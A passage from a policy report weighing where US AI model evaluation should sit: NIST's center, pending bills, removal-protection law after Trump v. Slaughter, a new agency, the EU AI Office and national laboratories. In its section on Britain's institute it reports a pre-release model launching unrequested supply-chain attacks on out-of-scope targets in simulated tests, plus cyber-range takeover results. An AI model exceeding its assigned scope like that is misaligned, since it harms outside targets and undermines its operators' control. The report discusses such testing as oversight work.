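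| A statute | The commerce secretary's freedom to rename or redirect the center by announcement | The uncertainty of yearly funding; the president's power to dismiss its head |
| Compulsory access | The center's dependence on developers' goodwill | The shortage of staff; officials' freedom to ignore the findings |
| A move out of NIST | The poor fit between enforcement and an agency that writes voluntary standards | White House control |

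### More money

The main House bill on the center, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the $10 million the center received in each of the last three fiscal years. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, considers $20 million insufficient, but a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee kept the bill from including more, Transformer explains. In committee, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. White House science director Michael Kratsios also favored more resources at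 a July hearing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so the disagreement is mostly about the amount.

The $100 million figure also appears in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. If each additional tester cost $500,000 a year, including computing power and secure offices, an extra $10 million would pay for 20 people and an extra $90 million for 180.

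The center would also need permission to hire them. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may employ. He proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too. Republican Senator Todd Young's bill, S. 3952, would expand the authority to hire such experts. Kratsios told the House committee that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". That is realistic given the pay gap with industry, but the center would regularly have to replace people who had just learned the job.

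A larger budget would not have prevented the White House from dismissing Collin Burns or stopping the center's reports in 2026.

### A basis in statute

Obernolte's bill would establish the center inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A commerce secretary could then no longer change its basic duties by press release. Transformer suggests this stability might also help it attract staff.

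A statute would preserve any conflict among the duties it assigns the center. The House Science Committee (2026) version would have the center measure AI risks, support the exchange of information about reducing them, and support continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. The last duty is milder than Lutnick's instruction to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, but it still gives the office that measures the AI industry's risks a role in promoting the industry.

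The bill would keep evaluations voluntary and confidential, and would shield the information developers share from public disclosure and use by regulators, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. These protections would give developers more reason to hand over versions of their models that lack safeguards, but could also give officials a legal argument for withholding reports. Congress could reduce that problem by protecting developers' secrets while requiring the center to publish its conclusions and describe its methods.

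If Congress wrote the center into law, it would also have to add a fixed term or restrictions on removal to protect the director, and recent Supreme Court decisions may limit its power to do so.

### Compulsory access

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that would no longer let developers refuse testing. NIST would set standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, including models that might escape a test environment. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance before release. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk.

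Cantwell had taken a more cautious position earlier in the year, co-sponsoring Young's bill to establish the center by statute and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Her October framework does not assign all testing to the center. A committee aide said that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need government experts, while an outside group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework leaves enforcement undecided, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Without reliable penalties, companies can easily evade a duty, as some plants in Gujarat did with their yearly audits.

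A separate group of senators discussed giving the government even stronger powers. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources.

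The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges". The choice would matter more under this bill than under the voluntary system because a test result could keep a product off the market. A company could also challenge the tester's methods in court. The center would therefore need careful records and reproducible results, which would take time and money.

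OpenAI's support for mandatory testing by the center makes compulsory access more politically plausible, but the extent of that access remains unsettled. A company could accept a legal duty to submit its models and still resist giving evaluators internal records or letting them interview staff.

Compulsory access would also clarify what the center is for. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have promoted independent evaluation firms, but their companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, AP notes. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if developers also arrange their own. The center's clearest advantage without compulsory access is its ability to run classified tests, but a legal right of access could also make it an evaluator that developers couldn't drop.

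### A move out of NIST

Under the committee's text of Obernolte's bill, the commerce secretary "may conduct" a study of moving the center to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but a secretary who opposed a move could choose not to order it.

The Great American AI Act would go further, moving the center out of NIST immediately but keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license private auditors. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed placing it in other departments, including Energy.

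Moving the center elsewhere within Commerce would give it some distance from NIST's voluntary tradition, but its parent department would still have to promote business. Moving it to another department would address that conflict. Neither move would free the center from the White House, since the president can dismiss the head of any department. A higher-ranking director might be included in more of the meetings where officials decide what to do about a model, but that depends on the president.

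Moving the center would also require it to transfer its agreements, rebuild some of its secure systems and persuade staff to stay. This work would be easier to justify if Congress had already decided to give the center duties that NIST can't perform well.

### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats will have majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate when the new Congress begins in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate legislation takes 60 votes to advance, so they will still need Republican votes, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Thune told Axios in September that the threats from AI were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*), but Trump's public statements give less reason for optimism.

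A House committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill on the center in June. He and Trahan had split their larger draft into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, but Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

In late November, he still hoped to pass the summer legislation before January 3, with $100 million a year for the center through 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that doesn't become law by then will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

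A dispute over state laws makes it harder to fund the center through a combined package. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the draft's safety provisions so that they would override only weaker state laws. A separate bill for the center could avoid this dispute, but small provisions can be easier to pass as part of a larger package.

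The Senate negotiations stalled before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks afterward. By November he was talking about common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Thune will lose his post as majority leader in January. Cantwell, who took no part in his negotiations, could chair the Commerce Committee again, which would give her framework a better chance of becoming a bill. OpenAI's call for mandatory testing is closer to her proposal than to the voluntary House bill. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what final legislation would contain.

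### The case for staying at NIST

Testing an AI model is largely a measurement problem, and measurement is NIST's specialty. Evaluators have to decide what a score represents, how uncertain it is and whether another laboratory would get the same result. The center's GLM-5.2 assessment showed that it can do this. NIST can also measure the wrong thing, as its work on face recognition shows, but an evaluator housed elsewhere would need the same measurement skills.

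The center already has staff who would be hard to replace. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. A new institution would have to recruit from the same small group. But AP reports that staff have left, so this advantage is shrinking.

Companies also know the center and have signed agreements with it. NIST doesn't punish them for what it finds, so they may be more willing to share sensitive information and let testers look for embarrassing flaws if they expect useful criticism. A developer that expects a penalty may have its lawyers review every answer.

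### The case against it

NIST lacks experience with the work that compulsory testing would require. A regulator sets deadlines, demands documents, issues penalties and defends its decisions in court. NIST is used to developing standards that companies choose to follow. It could hire lawyers and investigators, but that would change the agency's character, and companies might become more cautious even with staff who had nothing to do with enforcement.

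The Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer reports that some lawmakers see a potential conflict between this mission and the center's safety work. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous could reduce exports or investor confidence, both of which the department has reason to protect. The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are weak evidence of how the department would treat such a finding on its own, since the decision to impose them came mainly from people around the president.

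Enforcement could make developers cooperate less in ways that are hard to detect. A company could comply with the law by delivering a model and answering direct questions, but stop volunteering early results or sending engineers to explain odd behavior. The center could end up with worse information despite its stronger legal position.

The events of 2026 suggest that this risk is manageable. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the center while the government was delaying or restricting their models. But they had strong reasons to cooperate because officials could delay or block sales, so these cases don't show that the companies would be as open about less urgent matters. Congress could protect some of that openness by having the center run tests and another office impose penalties. Congress would still have to decide when the testers must tell that office what they learn, since developers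 would treat them as part of the regulator if they reported everything.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has a larger evaluator, the AI Security Institute, which lacks regulatory powers. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Comparisons with the NIST center published by AP and Transformer imply that the institute's budget is about $80 million to $90 million a year. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would bring the center's budget to about a quarter of the institute's, and $100 million would put it slightly ahead.

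The British institute also has more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer. The ratio between their budgets is even larger, so the British institute can spend more per employee on salaries, computing and equipment.

Britain's institute can't compel developers to submit models or stop them from releasing one. Its influence comes partly from its connections inside the government. It contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The British case suggests that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still publish unwelcome findings, although American critics worry about the NIST center's links to the White House.

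One of the institute's most demanding evaluations takes place on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where testers can run attacks safely. The range imitates a company's network, and an AI agent has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators count the completed steps, so they can measure progress even when the full attack fails.

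The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models with the same budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In April, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the larger token budget.

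The simulated network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended company. An evaluator's budget can also affect its conclusions. An institute that could afford only 10 million tokens per attempt would have found that Opus 4.6 completed about 10 steps instead of 16, underestimating the model even if it ran the test correctly.

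In September 2026, the institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its assigned task. OpenAI provided a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers, the filters for dangerous cybersecurity activity, switched off. Testers looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had requested the attacks, and the targets were outside the permitted scope.

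The tests ran in a simulation, and the public version of Astra has filters that the tested version lacked, so the percentages do not estimate how often customers will see this behavior. The comparison with Sol is more informative. It suggests that the newer model was much more likely to go beyond its instructions in this setting, a change that a test of capability alone could have missed.

### How much money explains

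Money probably explains much of the institute's breadth. Building a realistic network takes specialists, and testing a single model with ten attempts of 100 million tokens each uses a billion tokens. A larger staff also lets some people develop new tests while others examine the latest release, which is difficult for a small office facing a 30-day deadline.

It explains less about the quality of individual tests. Despite its small budget, the NIST center found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and it has worked on several joint evaluations with the British institute. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center. But developers write those documents, and the center may have reported findings privately or concentrated on classified risks.

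Permission to publish matters too, and it costs little. The center tested GPT-5.6 but has not published a report comparable to the British results on Astra. If the current restrictions on publishing remained, even a center with a $100 million budget might produce excellent evaluations that only developers and a few officials could read.

The British institute may also find it politically easier to publish bad results, because most of the models it examines come from American companies and their failures embarrass its own government less than they would embarrass Washington. However, Britain wants investment from those companies, and the institute needs their permission to test unreleased models. If a company withdrew that permission after a harsh report, the institute could use its larger budget to test more public products, but it could not buy early access to the company's next model.

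The Astra report also shows the limits of testing without regulatory powers. It appeared on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model. The institute may have given OpenAI its findings earlier, but OpenAI was free to decide whether they justified delaying the release.

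## A new federal agency

Moving the NIST center to another office or department would leave it under the president's control. One reason to create a new agency instead is that it might be more independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made that independence much harder to achieve, at least for an agency with the power to approve or block models. A new agency could still have a clearer mission, more staff and stronger legal powers than the NIST center.

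### Three legal forms

Congress usually gives a new agency one of three forms. A *multi-member commission* decides by majority vote. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law. A *single-headed executive agency*, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, has one administrator and sits outside the departments. A *cabinet department* has a secretary at its head and can contain large agencies of its own, as the Department of Health and Human Services contains the FDA.

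| | Commission | Single-headed agency | Cabinet department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates each member and the Senate confirms; terms are usually staggered, often with a limit on seats per party | The president nominates one head and the Senate confirms | The same, and the secretary joins the cabinet |
| Dismissal | Formerly only for stated causes; since June 2026 probably at will if the commission enforces the law | At will | At will |
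| Budget | Appropriations or fees; some commissions send their requests directly to Congress | Appropriations or fees; requests go through the White House budget office | The same, though a secretary may have more influence over the request |
| Rulemaking | Members vote; the White House has also claimed a right of review since 2025 | The head decides, subject to White House review | The secretary decides, subject to White House review |

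Congress designed commissions to resist pressure. The FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members can belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. A new president therefore had to wait for seats to open. A commission is also harder to silence than a single head. If most members of an AI commission approved a model despite bad test results, a dissenting member could tell the public, though she might keep quiet if the president could dismiss her for it.

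### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

*Removal protection* is a legal rule that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld such a rule for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a commissioner who opposed his policies, without giving any of the causes the law allowed. After Humphrey died, the executor of his estate sued for his back pay. The Court considered the FTC's work closer to that of a legislature or a court than to the president's.

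Congress relied on this decision for decades when it created commissions, but the Court gradually narrowed it. In 2020 and 2021, according to Ballotpedia, the Court ended removal protection at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the federal housing finance regulator, each led by one person. In 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

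The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it on his behalf. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. He also stated a broad general test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

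Roberts also argued that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress. The three dissenting justices said the decision upset more than a century of practice and would create "chaos" for lower courts and agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

### What Congress could still protect

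The majority accepted that an agency exercising no executive power need not answer to the president, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Roberts cited an older case describing powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as merely an aid to legislation. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the section containing that passage, so it had only five votes.

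These passages suggest that the answer for an AI evaluator depends on its powers:

| What the evaluator could do | Could Congress protect its head from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| License models, write binding rules or impose penalties | Almost certainly not |
| Compel developers to give access, but only report its findings | Unclear |
| Test models that developers provide voluntarily, and publish the results | Probably, if the evaluator is outside the executive branch |

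Compelling access looks like executing a law against a private company, especially if refusal leads to a fine. But congressional committees can themselves demand evidence by subpoena, so an evaluator that gathered evidence for them might count as assisting Congress. The Court's opinion partly supports both readings.

Putting the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO, would probably give it the strongest legal protection. The president can't dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A similar AI evaluator could test models and publish reports, but another agency would have to enforce any rules. The evaluator would also depend on Congress for money. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised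 it on science for more than 20 years. To test for weapons risks, the evaluator would also need secrets held by agencies that the president controls.

A lower-ranking official in a department might also keep some protection against removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court didn't directly address "inferior officers", whose supervisors report to the president. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had allowed such protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. The director of a testing center might qualify, but a secretary of AI clearly would not. The president could still dismiss the director's boss and appoint someone more willing to find cause to fire the director.

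The Federal Reserve is a poor model for an AI evaluator. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted 5–4, according to Texas Standard, to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision as upholding the governors' removal protection, while the National Constitution Center calls it a narrow ruling about Cook's chance to argue her case. In either reading, the Federal Reserve's special position rests on its resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, a history that a new AI agency does not have.

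Congress can still set procedures that make an agency harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. But the president could dismiss enough members to stop the agency from acting. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in January 2025, when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. If an AI agency lost its quorum, every new model would be blocked if developers needed the agency's approval, but every model would get through if they only had to wait for a deadline to pass.

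Congress should also plan for a court to strike down any removal protection it writes. The Supreme Court has usually removed the invalid protection and left the rest of the agency intact. If Congress gives an AI commission great power because it expects the commission to be independent, such a ruling could leave that power with the president. Congress could write into the law that the commission's strongest powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

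### Technical judgments in court

A developer could also challenge the new agency's decisions in court. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

The decision matters more for the legal standard the agency applies to test results than for the results themselves. Suppose a law forbids the release of models that pose a "catastrophic risk". A court would probably defer to an agency's finding that a model could carry out most of a simulated cyberattack, as Mythos Preview did, if the evidence supported it. But a judge could decide independently whether this ability is a catastrophic risk under the law.

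Congress could reduce the uncertainty by expressly authorizing the agency to define "catastrophic risk". Judges would then check whether the agency had stayed within that authority and explained its decision. They would not choose their own definition.

The Court has also curbed agencies' power to decide complaints before in-house judges, as Accounting Today notes. An AI agency might therefore have to sue in federal court to collect some fines, and those cases would take longer than a typical model stays on the market.

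### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) proposed an independent oversight body in September 2023. Their one-page framework would have required licenses for companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have been subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework didn't explain how to protect the body from the president, which seemed less urgent while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. Congress never passed the framework. The two senators later proposed a bill, summarized by Congress Docket, for compulsory testing in the Department of Energy.

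The most ambitious recent proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, and a scientific board would advise the department. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

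The bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the secretary would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems until the department had a full staff and had written its safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes these terms. Without exceptions, the bans on modification and fine-tuning could stop developers from fixing security flaws and evaluators from fine-tuning systems to uncover hidden abilities.

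The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their release at the bill's introduction instead described systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity. The difference matters because some could argue that existing models already meet the earlier definition. Any tester would need a much more precise definition, and under *Loper Bright* judges might ultimately decide what it means.

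As an evaluator, the department would have excellent access but little independence. The same secretary would write the rules, approve models and enforce the law, and the president could dismiss the secretary at any time. A president could appoint a secretary to approve everything out of opposition to regulation, or to block a company's models as punishment.

Opponents of the department could also prolong the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Congress could refuse to fund enough staff, or the president could decline to nominate a secretary, and developers would bear the burden of the delay. Gottheimer's bill instead lets a company deploy its model if the government misses its deadline, which leaves the public with the risk.

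Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework for a National AI Charter Authority on October 1. It would require AI companies to hold public charters and renew them every 10 years. The authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, but larger companies would need approval from Congress. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), which notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company".

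Jayapal's plan moves the most important decisions from the president to Congress, but those decisions would still be political. Members would be voting on the future of companies that may employ their constituents or fund their opponents. If approval took the form of a law, the president could veto it.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds when it was introduced, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, wants her party to put the bill's main provisions at the top of its agenda in the next Congress. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing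 of any AI law as uncertain under divided government. Committee politics could also be an obstacle. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against even a select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Less disruptive bills include the Frontier Act, which would add only an under secretary at the Commerce Department.

### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and accidents

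The FDA's history shows how much it matters whether a product can go on sale when the reviewing agency doesn't act. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete and restarting the clock. In 1962, Congress began requiring FDA approval before sale, along with proof that the drug worked.

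A new federal agency with the power to license AI models could solve an evaluator's access problem, because a company that can't sell its product without approval has a strong reason to hand over data. Judging a general-purpose model would be harder than judging a drug, which has a stated use and dose. The agency would need its own testers, or it could end up relying on companies' data, as the FDA has with AI medical devices.

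The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let selected employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out some certification work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, much of this work concerned a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work.

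An agency can reasonably delegate routine checks, but it needs enough expertise to recognize which checks aren't routine. An AI agency that couldn't match developers' salaries would struggle to hire that expertise. It might let a developer's own staff decide whether a change to a model was minor, even though that decision determines how much testing the model gets.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows what an agency can achieve without enforcement power. It investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. But it can't make anyone act quickly. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut, it called for technology that could stop trains automatically. Congress didn't require this on major lines until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railroads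 finished installing it in 2020.

The influence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) depends on public reports, which the NIST center has rarely been free to publish about American models. An AI evaluator that also lacked enforcement power would need at least the right to publish. Its leaders might also have a stronger claim to protection from removal than those of a licensing agency, though even the NTSB can subpoena evidence and decides some appeals from pilots. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, despite a law limiting the grounds for removal.

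### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator, the AI Office, that can compel developers to submit to testing. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and apply to American companies that offer models in Europe.

The office can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying with the law, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue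 or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or breaking the underlying rules.

Unlike the FDA, the AI Office doesn't approve products before sale. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and manage the risks themselves, and the office can step in when it doubts the results. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, almost the same threshold the Sanders–Casar bill uses.

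By early December the office had held its new powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them. Investigations can begin with document requests and private discussions, so the public may not learn of one until much later. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the law.

The office's earlier work is easier to assess. In July 2025 the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The same year, the Commission offered outside organizations contracts worth about €9 million to help the office evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Although the law gave the office authority over the models,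 the office still had to buy some of the expertise to test them.

The EU's AI Office has limited political independence. It belongs to a Commission department that also promotes AI in Europe, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the NIST center's. But the AI Act itself sets out the office's powers, and American politicians can't dismiss its head. If the office publishes thorough evaluations of American models, Americans could learn things that their own government keeps secret.

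### Would a new agency be worth the trouble?

A new agency could take years to become useful. The CFPB opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, but it had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. AI can change a great deal in that time. METR's expanded task suite was too easy for the best models within four months. Congress could save time by transferring the NIST center's staff and agreements to the new agency, if the staff were willing to move. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop advanced development while the government catches up. This would give the department time, but it would also give the industry a reason to fight the bill much harder than it would fight a larger NIST center.

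Creating the agency also wouldn't guarantee its survival. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to stop nearly all their work, though Congress had not closed the bureau. A future president could do much the same to an AI agency.

Political misuse is a more serious concern than ordinary government incompetence. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* makes both arguments against the Sanders–Casar department. It cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak but concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. It also warns that a cabinet-level agency would decide which advanced systems could go ahead. *Slaughter* makes this warning more persuasive, since the president can dismiss the official who makes that decision. Public standards and court review would limit abuse but not prevent it. Keeping the testers separate from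 the officials who approve systems would also help, because a secretary who ignored a published test result would have to explain why.

Companies could capture the agency as well. Large developers can afford lawyers, lobbyists and long applications, and they employ many of the people the agency would want to hire. Strict conflict-of-interest rules like those in the 2023 framework would reduce the problem. Developers could capture the existing center too, but a licensing agency would be a more valuable target because a company that influenced it could keep competitors off the market.

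Technical rules may also go out of date before they take effect. Agencies often need more than a year to propose a rule, consider comments and issue a final version. A fixed computing threshold can miss a small but dangerous model while covering a large, harmless one. Congress could put general goals in the law and let the agency update its tests, but after *Loper Bright* the law would have to grant that authority clearly. Specifying the tests in the law would leave less room for lawsuits, but the law might soon require the wrong tests.

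Requiring approval before release would probably slow development, which could delay medical advances as well as reduce sales. Casar has answered that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that no other industry sets its own limits through voluntary commitments. His answer supports some regulation but not necessarily his pause. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Some in the industry also object to an American pause without an international agreement, since foreign developers could continue. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would take effect even without them.

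The voluntary system isn't always faster than an approval agency would be, as the delay to GPT-5.6 showed. A law could at least require published standards and set a deadline for the decision.

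## National laboratories and other public research laboratories

Congress could set up evaluators in public laboratories faster than it could build a new agency, because the laboratories already have scientists with security clearances, guarded sites and some of the world's fastest computers. The best known is Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The federal government owns the site, but a private company, Triad National Security, runs it and employs the staff. The laboratory's main customer is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

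Lawrence Livermore in California works the same way. Contractors run all but one of the department's 17 national laboratories. The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to an earlier U.S. Senate bill on AI at the department.

Los Alamos and Livermore are two of the country's roughly 40 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Another is Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Pentagon. In 2014 NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, chose the nonprofit MITRE to run an FFRDC for cybersecurity. The department could therefore sponsor a similar center for AI evaluation without giving the job to the Department of Energy.

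### Sponsors, contracts and pay

The agency that sponsors an FFRDC signs an agreement of up to five years that states the center's purpose. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the center and how well the center has performed. NNSA also grades its contractors every year, and the grade affects their fees. A contractor that performs poorly can lose its contract. In 2014, a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst in an underground repository. NNSA later invited new bids to run the laboratory, and Triad took over in 2018.

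This arrangement gives scientists some distance from politicians. A tester at Los Alamos works for Triad and holds no federal office, so *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't apply to her and the president can't dismiss her. But the sponsor decides what the laboratory works on and can end a project by withdrawing the money. It can also control what the laboratory publishes, especially if the work is classified.

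Federal contracting rules require FFRDCs to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, because sponsors give them unusual access to sensitive information. FFRDCs must disclose their affairs to the sponsor and may not use that access to compete with private firms. They may work for others with the sponsor's approval, and the Energy laboratories often sign joint research agreements with companies. A contract for AI evaluation would need a rule on whether a laboratory could accept research money from a developer whose models it tests.

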